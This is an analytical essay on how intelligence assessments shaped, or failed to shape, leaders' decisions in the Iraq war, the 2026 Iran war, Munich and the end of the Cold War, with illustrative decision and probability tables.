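The evidence of indirect pressure is better. Rovner notes that the agencies' judgments became much more alarming from the summer of 2002, as the White House moved toward war. Earlier estimates had put Iraq's chemical stockpile at no more than 100 tons. The October estimate raised the upper limit to 500 tons, a figure based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before 1991. Officials also kept asking the same questions, which showed analysts what answer the officials hoped for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures*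 (2004) is more cautious, finding that the shift suggests undue influence but does not prove it.

Jervis replies that much of the shift had other causes. The CIA reached its view of the tubes in spring 2001, before there was much pressure, and detailed reports of mobile laboratories began arriving in 2000, under President Clinton. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes. The American agencies resisted even heavier pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001.

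The last point is weaker than the others. Daniel Nexon objected in Duck of Minerva that officials resist pressure when they think they can succeed, so the agencies could have resisted it over al-Qaeda and still yielded to it over weapons. Most analysts doubted the link to al-Qaeda, but almost none doubted that Iraq had some banned weapons, so anyone who did would have had little support.

The WMD Commission's own report also contains evidence of a milder kind of pressure. An Energy Department analyst said that nobody had pressured his department, but that it "did not want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts in the CIA's weapons office described managers who rewarded findings that fitted the consensus. This could easily produce motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. People who reason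 this way can honestly deny that anyone pressured them.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gave too much weight to the cases of two CIA analysts who lost their posts after questioning the weapons evidence. By the commission's account, they raised their doubts in late 2003, after the invasion. Their treatment shows that the CIA was slow to admit mistakes, but it does much less to explain how the CIA made them.

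Jervis finds the best evidence of politicization in the American and British agencies' failure to revise their estimates after inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The inspectors found nothing at a supposed germ weapons plant and saw Iraqis making rockets from the aluminium tubes. Britain's Butler inquiry called the lack of interest in reassessing the estimates "odd". When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". If the analysts also believed that war was certain, they had little reason to re-examine their estimates.

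Politicians and their staffs distorted the intelligence most clearly when they presented it to the public. On 4 October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper that left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down the disagreements. The WMD Commission partly blamed a rushed attempt to match the paper to the secret estimate, but the changes hid the doubts from anyone without a security clearance. In London, one of Blair's staff working on a public dossier about Iraq's weapons wrote that the more they advertised that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, the better. Blair told the public that Iraq could fire chemical weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that the report concerned short-range battlefield weapons. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the Senate committee concluded in June 2008 that the intelligence of the time had not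 supported several of the Bush administration's claims.

Jervis argues that leaders had to exaggerate in public because the agencies had not given them what they wanted. His argument is persuasive about al-Qaeda, but it accounts less well for a famous British memo of July 2002, in which the head of MI6 reported from Washington that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy." The sentence before this one mentions both terrorism and weapons, yet Jervis takes the remark to refer only to al-Qaeda, because the British agreed with the Americans about the weapons.

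### An estimate few people read and a warning few people used

Senate Democrats, not the White House, asked for the October estimate, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. Congress received it on 1 October and voted to authorise war ten days later. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, reports that, according to the staff who kept the copies, only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before voting. Neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read all of it at the time.

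Reading it would not have reassured them much, since its main judgments were alarming. But they would have learned that the government's nuclear experts rejected the best evidence for a nuclear programme, and that the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to use his supposed weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded.

The agencies produced only two other joint classified assessments of Iraq in the months before the war, according to The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right*. Both were about what would follow Saddam's fall, and they were much more accurate. In the National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), written that January for the State Department, analysts expected a deeply divided society with little experience of democracy. Britain's Chilcot inquiry, in *Planning and preparation for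 a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, January to March 2003*, quotes their warning of a "significant chance" that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it. In the other assessment, on the regional effects, the agencies expected Iran and al-Qaeda to exploit the invasion.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in its *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007) that these warnings had reached the highest levels of government and that the administration "didn't plan for any of them." Rockefeller was attacking a Republican president, and Pillar, one of the main critics of how leaders used intelligence on Iraq, had supervised the first assessment himself. Still, anyone can now compare the text of the warnings with what happened.

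Bush replied that "we were warned about a lot of things, some of which happened", and that he had weighed the risks against the rewards. This was a fair point, since the agencies had also warned him about weapons that did not exist, but he could have prepared for civil conflict without being certain it would happen. The analysts had said an occupying force might prevent it, so their warning was also a reason to send enough troops and plan how to govern the country.

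### What an honest estimate could have changed

Jervis thinks Bush was moving toward war by the winter of 2001–02 and that new information would not have stopped him. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) that Bush spent 2002 threatening force in the hope that Saddam would give way, and decided to invade only in early 2003. Leffler draws on interviews with Bush's officials, who have an interest in portraying him as open-minded. But if Leffler is right, an estimate in October 2002 could still have affected the decision.

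Blair had committed himself earlier than he admitted in public. In July 2002 he wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), a review of the Chilcot inquiry's report, finds no evidence that either leader believed Iraq could be disarmed while Saddam ruled it. Both later said they would have gone to war even if they had known the truth about Saddam's weapons. Neither can be sure of this, and each had a reason to say it, since otherwise he would have had to admit that the war had been unnecessary.

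The analysts could not honestly have told them that Iraq had disarmed. At best, the analysts could have written that Iraq probably had some banned weapons, that they had no firm evidence of a nuclear programme, and that Saddam might start one later. To see what difference this might have made, suppose a leader rates the harm from an Iraq with active weapons programmes at 100 and believes a war would end that danger. He goes to war if 100 multiplied by the chance that the programmes exist is greater than the harm he expects from the war. The figures below are made up.

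| Chance that Iraq has active programmes | Expected harm without war | Expected harm from war | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 20 (a quick victory) | War |
| 60% | 60 | 20 (a quick victory) | War |
| 90% | 90 | 70 (a long occupation) | War |
| 60% | 60 | 70 (a long occupation) | No war |

In this example, the leader holds back only if he both corrects the weapons estimate and believes the warnings about the occupation. Most arguments about Iraq concern the weapons estimate (the first column), but the January assessments were about the occupation (the third column), and they arrived after most of the public argument for war was over.

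Political scientists disagree about which column explains the war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), emphasise uncertainty about weapons. If a strong state could always see a rival start building a bomb, it could deter the rival by threatening to attack, and there would be no war. When the rival can build in secret, it may be tempted to finish a bomb before revealing it. The strong state knows this and may attack without proof, even if the rival is building nothing. On this view, Bush could have been rational, and a reliable way of seeing what Iraq was doing would have prevented the war.

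David Lake, in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), puts more weight on self-deception. He argues that American leaders ignored the likely burden of governing Iraq after the fighting, although they had plenty of information about it. Saddam deceived himself as well. By late 2002 he had apparently decided that the Americans would not invade, because they already had the military presence they wanted in the region.

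Debs and Monteiro's theory does not easily explain why Bush attacked before the inspectors had finished. From November 2002 the inspectors were giving the United States the kind of information that the theory treats as missing. No inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, as Debs and Monteiro could reply, but a government that badly wanted to know would probably have waited for more results. Lake better explains why leaders neglected the occupation. His account does less to explain why they feared the weapons, since intelligence services that did not want war feared them too.

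Leffler's account of fear after 11 September helps to fill that gap. Officials who had failed to prevent the deaths of nearly 3,000 people dreaded a second attack with worse weapons, and Bush would no longer tolerate a risk that earlier presidents had accepted. In the example, this means the leader assigns a higher harm to an armed Iraq. If he rates it at 200 instead of 100, he goes to war in all four rows, even with an honest weapons estimate and a realistic view of the occupation.

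An honest estimate might have had more effect on the people whose support Bush needed. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23, with 29 Democrats in favour. To defeat it, 28 of the 77 would have had to change sides, including nearly all of those Democrats if no Republicans joined them. That seems unlikely, because an election was a month away and even a cautious estimate would have said that Iraq probably had banned weapons.

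Blair was more politically vulnerable than Bush. Many in his own party opposed the war, and Jervis doubts that he could have fought it without a legal opinion in its favour, which depended on Iraq having broken its promises to disarm. The White House badly wanted British support because of its effect on American opinion. If British intelligence had publicly admitted how little it knew, Blair might have had to stay out of the war, and Bush would have found it harder to persuade Americans to support it.

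## Missing information or motives: the Iran war of 2026 as a test

Bush's and Blair's claims that they would have invaded Iraq anyway are poor evidence of whether better information could have changed their minds. How a leader treated the information at the time is better evidence. This includes whether he had the relevant fact or tried to get it, whether he gave something up to avoid hearing it (for example, by shutting a useful adviser out of a meeting), and whether he changed course when told.

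If he lacked the fact, wanted it and would have acted on it, a better adviser could have solved the problem. If he had the fact and went ahead anyway, he may have dismissed the report because it was unwelcome, which is motivated reasoning. Or he may have believed the report and decided that his aim was worth the risk. In that case he was neither ignorant nor biased, and repeating the warning would not have changed his decision.

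An attack alone doesn't show whether a leader accepted the risk or used motivated reasoning to play it down. Suppose analysts tell two presidents that if they attack a certain country, there is an 80% chance that it will close a vital shipping route, causing 40 units of harm. The first president believes them and expects 32 units of harm, but he attacks because he values the aim at 50. The second values the aim at only 20, so he wouldn't attack if he believed the analysts. He persuades himself that the chance is 20%, expects 8 units of harm, and attacks too. The two would still take different precautions if extra minesweepers cost 5 units and halved the harm from a closure. The first would send them because he would expect them to prevent 16 units of harm, while the second would expect them to prevent only 4 and wouldn't send them.

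| | Missing information | Motivated reasoning | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he have the fact? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did he avoid hearing it? | No | Often | No |
| What did he do when told? | Changed course | Explained it away | Went ahead, but prepared |
| Did the harm surprise him? | Yes | Yes | No |

A leader may also disbelieve a report for the respectable reason that he distrusts whoever wrote it.

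### Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon within a year or even a few months. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* contrasts this with the American intelligence agencies' view that Iran had not decided to build one. President Trump said Gabbard was wrong. When a reporter told him that the agencies had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a bomb, he answered, "Well then my intelligence community is wrong." American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

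Trump had the agencies' judgment, so missing information does not explain why he ignored it. He could have accepted it and still wanted to bomb, since Iran had a large stock of enriched uranium and might have decided to build a weapon later. Instead, he said the agencies had the facts wrong but offered no new evidence of Iran's intentions. Vice President JD Vance later said he trusted Trump's "instincts" as much as the intelligence agencies, according to O'Neill (2025).

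Trump had been more cautious that spring. Doran, a scholar at the Hudson Institute, recounts a New York Times report from April 2025 that Trump had blocked Israeli strikes planned for May and chosen talks with Iran instead. The agencies' view of Iran's intentions was the same in April as in June, so it cannot explain why he first held back and then attacked.

### What Trump reportedly heard in February 2026

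The best evidence of a warning before the 2026 war concerns whether Iran's regime would survive. About a week before the attack of 28 February, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American agencies, finished a secret report on what might follow the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The council expected Iran's clerics and generals to follow their succession procedures and stay in power after either a narrow attack on the leadership or a much broader one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026), a Washington Post story, cites three unnamed people for this forecast, and Price and Jalonick (2026) of the Associated Press cite two. Both stories appeared within ten days of the first strikes, when nobody knew whether the regime would last, so the sources could not have invented the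 forecast to fit the outcome. But the White House did not say whether Trump had heard about the report before he approved the attack.

Evidence of the other warnings comes mostly from a Wall Street Journal report from late August. Political Wire's *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026) quotes the report's main passages. According to "people familiar with the meeting", Gabbard told Trump that killing Khamenei would probably bring to power a more hardline regime that was more open to nuclear weapons. She also said Iran would rush to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes, and would strike American forces and their partners in the region. Israel Hayom's *Trump received a warning on Iran fallout* (2026) adds that Trump had summoned her himself a few days before the war, and that senior commanders warned him about casualties and dwindling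 munitions.

By August the war was going badly, so officials had good reason to want to be remembered as having opposed it or warned about it. One of the warnings also sounds less definite in an earlier account by RUSI. It describes reports that the CIA thought hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, might replace Khamenei, but did not predict any outcome with certainty.

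Vance's doubts are partly on the record. In March Trump said that Vance had been "philosophically a little bit different than me" about the war, but he also dismissed the idea of a disagreement (Sloan 2026, *Trump admits Vance was ‘philosophically a little bit different than me’*). The details of Vance's doubts come from unnamed officials. According to the Journal, Vance argued that talks might still work and that Trump would have a stronger mandate to attack if they failed. Mediaite's *Explosive NY Times Report Reveals Vance Warned Iran War Would Be a ‘Disaster’* summarises a New York Times report that he first wanted no strikes, then tried to limit them, and finally argued for overwhelming force once war seemed certain.

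If these accounts are right, Trump had the facts and had asked for at least some of them. Some evidence suggests that he had made such facts easier to avoid. USC Dornsife notes that in January 2025 his administration stopped treating the intelligence director as a regular member of the National Security Council, where presidents traditionally discuss such decisions. But this happened a year before the war, and he may have just preferred a small circle of people he trusted.

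Trump also had a reason to distrust Gabbard. As recently as 2020 she was selling "No War With Iran" T-shirts, according to New Lines Magazine. Suppose he put the chance of Iran closing the strait at 50%, and thought Gabbard would warn him 95% of the time if Iran was going to close it and 80% of the time if it wasn't. Her warning should have raised his estimate only to 54%. A warning from someone just as likely to warn of a real closure, but who gave false alarms only 20% of the time, should have raised it to 83%. But distrust of Gabbard does not explain why Trump would ignore the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, whom he had also appointed and who reportedly called the idea of toppling the regime "farcical".

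### The case for attacking

Iran was unusually weak before the war. War on the Rocks' *What’s Going On In Iran?* lists the losses of Iran's allied militias, a declining economy and major protests. Netanyahu and some of Trump's senior aides told him that Iran was at its weakest in decades.

The New York Times reported that Netanyahu presented a four-part plan on 11 February. The attackers would kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, Iranians would rise up, and a secular leader would take over. The next day General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump that the Israelis "oversell". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem". The Times concluded that his decision did not depend on the uprising or the new leader.

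This makes the council's report less damning. Trump could have believed all of it and still wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop it arming militias and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, the aims the White House gave in March. But he also called on Iranians to overthrow their government on the day the war began, and later demanded a say in choosing their next leader. He may have seen regime change as desirable but not essential.

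The nuclear argument was weaker. PBS recalls that Trump said in June 2025 that he had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but when the 2026 war began, his aides said Iran had been weeks from a bomb. Iran's remaining 440 kilograms or so of enriched uranium were a real reason for concern, but at least one of the two claims was probably a large exaggeration.

Trump heard reassurance as well as warnings about the likely costs of the war. Officials who attended the briefings told the Journal that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Caine repeatedly promised to manage any difficulties. In August the White House told the Journal that Trump had devastated Iran's military and nuclear sites and would never allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon. Another White House official said that the Pentagon gave Trump accurate and impartial information, but neither official denied the warnings.

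It is unclear whether Israel's intelligence analysts shared Netanyahu's optimism. Two weeks into the war, senior Israeli officials told American diplomats that the regime was "not cracking" and that protesters would "get slaughtered", according to an embassy cable described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israel was publicly calling for an uprising at the time. The officials may have learned this from the first two weeks of bombing or known it before the war.

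Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence analyst, traces the fault to Israel's reaction to the surprise attack of 1973. In *The Negative and the Print* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argues that Israel became so afraid of missing a threat that it treated Iran as bent on destroying it and overlooked signs that Iran was mainly trying to survive. He calls his findings about 2026 provisional because they draw on press reports, think-tank papers and official statements. The findings help explain why Israel wanted a war, but are less helpful in explaining why it expected an easy one.

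### The warnings and the war so far

Most of the reported warnings have proved accurate. The new supreme leader is Khamenei's son Mojtaba, and Gabbard acknowledged in March that he was more hardline than his father, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026). In August, NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* found that the regime had taken an even harder line.

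The forecast about nuclear weapons is harder to check. In July American intelligence agencies believed that Mojtaba Khamenei wanted a bomb more than his father had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, but those agencies were in effect judging their own forecast. A public remark by Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's security council, is better evidence. He suggested in August that Iran might have to reconsider its rejection of nuclear weapons, according to Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026). This evidence suggests that Iran's leaders are more open to building a weapon, but it doesn't show that they have decided to build one.

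Iran effectively shut the strait and attacked American bases and allies. By late August, 18 American service members had died and more than 750 had been wounded. The strait has since partly reopened. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the American military had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through it in recent months, but that tankers were still being attacked and Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening it. The war has also achieved some of its aims, destroying much of Iran's air force and navy and badly damaging its missile programme, although Iran later restored many of its launchers.

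If Trump had knowingly accepted these risks, he would probably have prepared for them and not been surprised. RUSI argues that a government expecting wide retaliation would probably have sent more air defences to the Gulf states first, and that one expecting trouble in the strait might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before Iran's larger warships. Trump said that the attacks on the Gulf states had surprised him. He predicted a war of "four to five weeks" (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), and officials told the Journal that he later demanded to know why the bombing had not forced Iran to surrender.

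On balance, the evidence suggests that Trump accepted the low odds of regime change but did not really believe the warnings about retaliation and the strait, though some of it points the other way. Hegseth said of the strait, "We planned for it", and the Pentagon's target lists included warships and stores of mines. Air defences were also scarce, and moving more of them might have given the attack away.

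Trump had some grounds for doubting them. Iran had responded mildly to the strikes of June 2025, and in January 2026 American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with few losses. But a regime has much more reason to fight back when its survival is threatened. An Iran expert quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Hormuz Is a New Deterrent* said that Iran had seen the June attack as Israel pursuing its own strategic objectives, and the 2026 war as a "regime change war". Trump could therefore have made an honest mistake by relying on two misleading precedents. Reports that he readily accepted Hegseth's and Caine's assurances while dismissing other officials' doubts point more towards motivated reasoning, but they come from unnamed officials too.

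Trump changed course after the war began. He agreed to a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June, and called off a huge attack in late July after neighbouring governments begged him to. By then Gulf leaders and Republican politicians were telling him that the war was hurting him, and his own polls showed the same. Like Johnson after Tet, he seems to have responded more to damage he could see than to forecasts of it.

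### A failure of decision or of intelligence?

Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, argues in Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* that the intelligence agencies did their job and the president failed to use their work. He calls the problem "permission capture," in which sound intelligence loses influence because a leader prefers people who make action sound easy, who may include foreign leaders and loyal aides. Others around the leader learn to tell him what he wants to hear.

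He is probably right about the forecasts that have become public. If the reports are accurate, Trump heard that the regime would probably survive and the strait would probably close, so clearer wording would hardly have helped.

O'Neill considers the objection that Trump faced a "genuinely contested picture" and made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. He replies that most of Trump's senior security officials flatly rejected the idea of achieving regime change by force. But officials could reject that idea without opposing the war. In the New York Times's account, only Vance argued forcefully against attacking, and Caine set out the risks without making a recommendation. Trump probably cared more about whether the military could cope with Iran's retaliation, and he heard a good deal of optimism about that from the people responsible for fighting the war. If they honestly overestimated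 what bombing could do, then bad information was part of the failure.

"Permission capture" also does not distinguish a president who disbelieved the warnings from one who believed them and accepted the risk. A more credible messenger might persuade the first but not the second.

Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* is more sceptical of the agencies. It argues that the council could report in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme only because the council had changed its definition of such a programme. A president who shared this view would have had a reason to discount the council's judgment on Iran's nuclear plans, but much less reason to doubt that Iran could block a narrow strait on its own coast.

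### Records that could settle the question

Trump's daily intelligence briefs from February 2026 and a list of who received the council's report would help establish what he had been told. Notes from Gabbard's meeting with him would show how firmly she warned him, and whether he questioned her evidence or changed the subject. Records of the 12 February meeting could confirm whether he had already given up on regime change.

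The Pentagon's briefing papers may be the most important evidence. If they included an estimate of how long the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed, and the president knew that estimate when he approved the war, he accepted the risk. If his military advisers wrote that closure was unlikely, they misinformed him. If they gave closure a high probability but he ordered no preparations for it, motivated reasoning becomes the most likely explanation. Israel's pre-war assessments would show whether Netanyahu passed on his analysts' judgment or replaced it with his own.

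O'Neill wants Congress to receive a record of what the agencies had judged before any use of force, including their confidence, their disagreements and the assumptions behind the president's plan. Congress could then test later claims by the White House and by officials who say they warned it. The record would not show what the president himself believed, and presidents guard the papers that might, as Bush did with his daily briefs on Iraq.

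## Personal impressions of adversaries against formal assessments

Vance said he trusted Trump's "instincts" about Iran as much as he trusted the intelligence agencies, although Trump had never met Iran's supreme leader. Leaders who have met an adversary are often even surer that they understand him better than their analysts do, and some analysts agree. When Stansfield Turner, President Jimmy Carter's CIA director, briefed Carter on the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, he kept in mind that Carter, unlike him, had met Brezhnev and might be the better judge of what Brezhnev would do next.

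### What leaders notice and what analysts count

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes Turner's remark in her research on how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She had done intelligence work in the Israeli military, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Keren Yarhi-Milo*. For her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) and a 2013 article, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She studied British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

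Yarhi-Milo compared three theories. According to the capabilities theory, governments judge an adversary's aims by its weapons and worry more when it builds more. According to the behaviour theory, governments discount promises and look for sacrifices that, as Fearon argued, a bluffer would avoid, such as withdrawing an army from an occupied country. Yarhi-Milo's own theory is that leaders and intelligence services pay attention to different things. Leaders prefer vivid evidence, especially their own meetings with the adversary, and interpret it using what they already believe. Intelligence services prefer the evidence they are organised to collect, which is mostly about military strength.

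Soviet forces were growing throughout Carter's presidency, but his main advisers did not cite this when they explained their views of Soviet aims. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski soon decided that Soviet intervention in Ethiopia was part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was just taking an opportunity.

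Carter leaned towards Vance's view until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He then concluded that the Soviets were bent on expansion, but Vance thought their motive was mainly defensive. The behaviour theory does not easily explain why the same invasion persuaded Carter and not Vance. Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter also felt betrayed, because he believed he had reached an understanding with Brezhnev in Vienna that June. Soviet records since made public mostly support Vance, so Carter's sense of betrayal may have misled him.

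The American intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all based their arguments on military strength. According to a 1978 estimate, the Soviets were likely to stay assertive as long as they saw their own strength growing and the West's declining.

In all three cases, the capabilities theory described the intelligence services well but the leaders poorly. The behaviour theory described leaders moderately well. Yarhi-Milo's theory fits best, but it is also more flexible, since a historian can nearly always find some prior belief or vivid experience to explain what a leader thought. She acknowledges that it cannot predict when a leader will change his mind. The British evidence about intelligence services is weaker than the American because she relied mainly on reports by the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. The Foreign Office handled political intelligence,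 so the Chiefs unsurprisingly mostly counted weapons.

### Chamberlain and Hitler

In September 1938 Hitler was threatening to attack Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking border region. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times that month to prevent war. At their first private talk, the only other person in the room was Hitler's interpreter. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but thought Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word."

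Some members of Chamberlain's cabinet thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence than Chamberlain's personal impression of him. On 25 September 1938 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, objected that Hitler had conceded nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Chamberlain told Halifax that his change of view was "a horrible blow to me". Five days later, at Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland. Hitler had assured Chamberlain that he did not want the rest of Czechoslovakia, but he invaded it in March 1939.

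The Chiefs of Staff would not have corrected Chamberlain's main mistake, because during the crisis they shared his belief that Germany did not want all of Czechoslovakia. In April 1938 they had estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin did better in November, when he predicted that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939.

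Chamberlain also had a military reason to give way. On 20 September, General Hastings Ismay, a senior defence official, advised in a secret note (now on the National Archives website) that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months. This makes it hard to tell how much Chamberlain's impression of Hitler affected the agreement, since a leader who expects to give way has a motive to believe that the other man is honest.

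Intelligence from people closer to the German government was more accurate. According to *What's the context?* (2013), an essay on a British government history site, reports made clear that Hitler was determined to get what he wanted but did not yet want to fight Britain. *The inter-war years*, by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, describes how Wolfgang zu Putlitz, a diplomat and MI5 source in the German embassy in London, repeatedly warned that concessions made war more likely. A report of 7 November 1938, reproduced in The National Archives' *Record revealed*, quotes Hitler as saying that the more the democracies offered him, the more he would demand.

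Vernon Kell, the head of MI5, also made sure Chamberlain heard about a crude insult that Hitler used for him in private. This was the kind of vivid, personal evidence that Yarhi-Milo thinks leaders notice, but Chamberlain remained optimistic. That winter he doubted reports that Hitler was considering an attack on the West, partly because Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin, reassured him. Hitler did not attack in the west until 1940, so some scepticism about those reports was justified. Chamberlain stopped trusting Hitler's promises only after the invasion in March.

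Chamberlain may have received other warnings that historians cannot see. About 1,750 British intelligence reports from the months around Munich are missing, according to The Independent's *New clue in hunt for spy documents that mysteriously vanished* (2018).

By mid-1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded that Hitler was determined to change the map of Eastern Europe, and soon. He did not need to meet Hitler or count German divisions to reach this view. He relied heavily on Hitler's writings and on what Germans were hearing in speeches, broadcasts and schools. Such statements can be insincere, but Hitler had less reason to hide his aims from Germans he wanted to prepare for war than from a British prime minister he wanted to reassure.

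### Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. He first met its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985, and a month later he still thought Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. They met three more times, in Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow, and Reagan came to regard him as almost a friend.

Gorbachev also made concessions. In 1987 he agreed to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles under which the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States did. Reagan had privately given him lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some began to receive exit permits. In the spring of 1988 Soviet troops started leaving Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. When Reagan visited Moscow that spring, he said the "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era."

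American intelligence estimates were slower to change.

| Date | Reagan's view | Formal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1985 | Gorbachev still holds traditional Soviet goals | Gorbachev wants better relations in order to protect Soviet military power |
| Late 1987 | Moscow is at least starting to take real steps | Gorbachev is pursuing the old goals by friendlier means |
| Mid-1988 | The Cold War is over | No significant break with traditional goals |
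| Mid-1989 | (Out of office) | Analysts begin to revise their view of Soviet goals |

In November 1989, five days after the Berlin Wall fell, American intelligence analysts still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked Soviet attack on Western Europe. The CIA also failed to foresee the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, heard about it in September 1987 from the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, whom he had come to trust, five months before Gorbachev announced it in February 1988.

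The analysts had reasons for their doubts. Soviet forces were still modernising, and Gorbachev did want relief from the arms race so that he could rebuild the economy. But the agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which made the Soviet Union look more hostile. Yarhi-Milo points out that their reasoning was also partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then used those estimates to judge the intentions.

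She does not judge who read Gorbachev or Hitler correctly, since that would require knowing what each man privately intended. Hitler's deception is clear enough from what he did. Gorbachev is harder to judge because his aims may have changed, so analysts who distrusted him in 1986 were not necessarily wrong. By 1988, however, Reagan was much closer to the truth than the estimates were.

It is less clear how much the meetings contributed to this. Reagan changed his mind only after large concessions, which analysts could also see. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan and still thought Soviet aims were aggressive. Weinberger had spent much less time with Soviet leaders, but he had also started out more hawkish than Reagan. The meetings may have made Reagan more willing to take the concessions seriously.

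### Sincerity and lie detection

*The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) argues that leaders treat their impressions of each other as real evidence of sincerity. These impressions can also be bad, as Kennedy's was when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961. The paper describes how leaders form judgments, and Yarhi-Milo herself calls judging sincerity this way "extremely risky".

Marcus Holmes is more optimistic in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013). He thinks people who meet in person get clues to each other's intentions that can be quite accurate under certain conditions. He bases this on research into the brain's mirroring system, which he believes lets us simulate what is happening in another person's brain. But it is much easier to tell that someone means to pick up a cup than to tell whether he means to keep a treaty.

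Holmes also argues that a meeting helps an honest leader convince the other side, which seems more plausible. In William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, he gives the example of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet officials feared might be cover for a real attack. He says the episode convinced Reagan that he needed to meet a Soviet leader and explain that the United States did not intend to attack.

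Experiments on lie detection give little support to leaders who trust their own impressions of adversaries. Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or aids. *In their own words*, a paper on fraud victims, reports that the participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. People also tend to overestimate their ability to detect lies, according to *Lying about money and game points by men and women*.

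Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that his rival is sincere or deceiving him. If the leader is as good at detecting lies as the average participant, he will believe a truthful rival 61% of the time and a lying one 53% of the time. If the rival seems truthful, the leader should therefore raise his estimate of the chance that the rival is sincere only from 50% to 54%. The figures in the last two rows below are made up.

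| Evidence | How often a sincere rival gives it | How often a deceiver gives it | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems truthful in a meeting | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Grants a small private request | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives up valuable weapons | 60% | 5% | 92% |

If the three pieces of evidence were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 95%, mostly because of the weapons. On these figures, Reagan had good reason to trust Gorbachev by 1988 even if he was no better than average at reading faces. Chamberlain had little besides the first kind of evidence, and Hitler's record counted against it.

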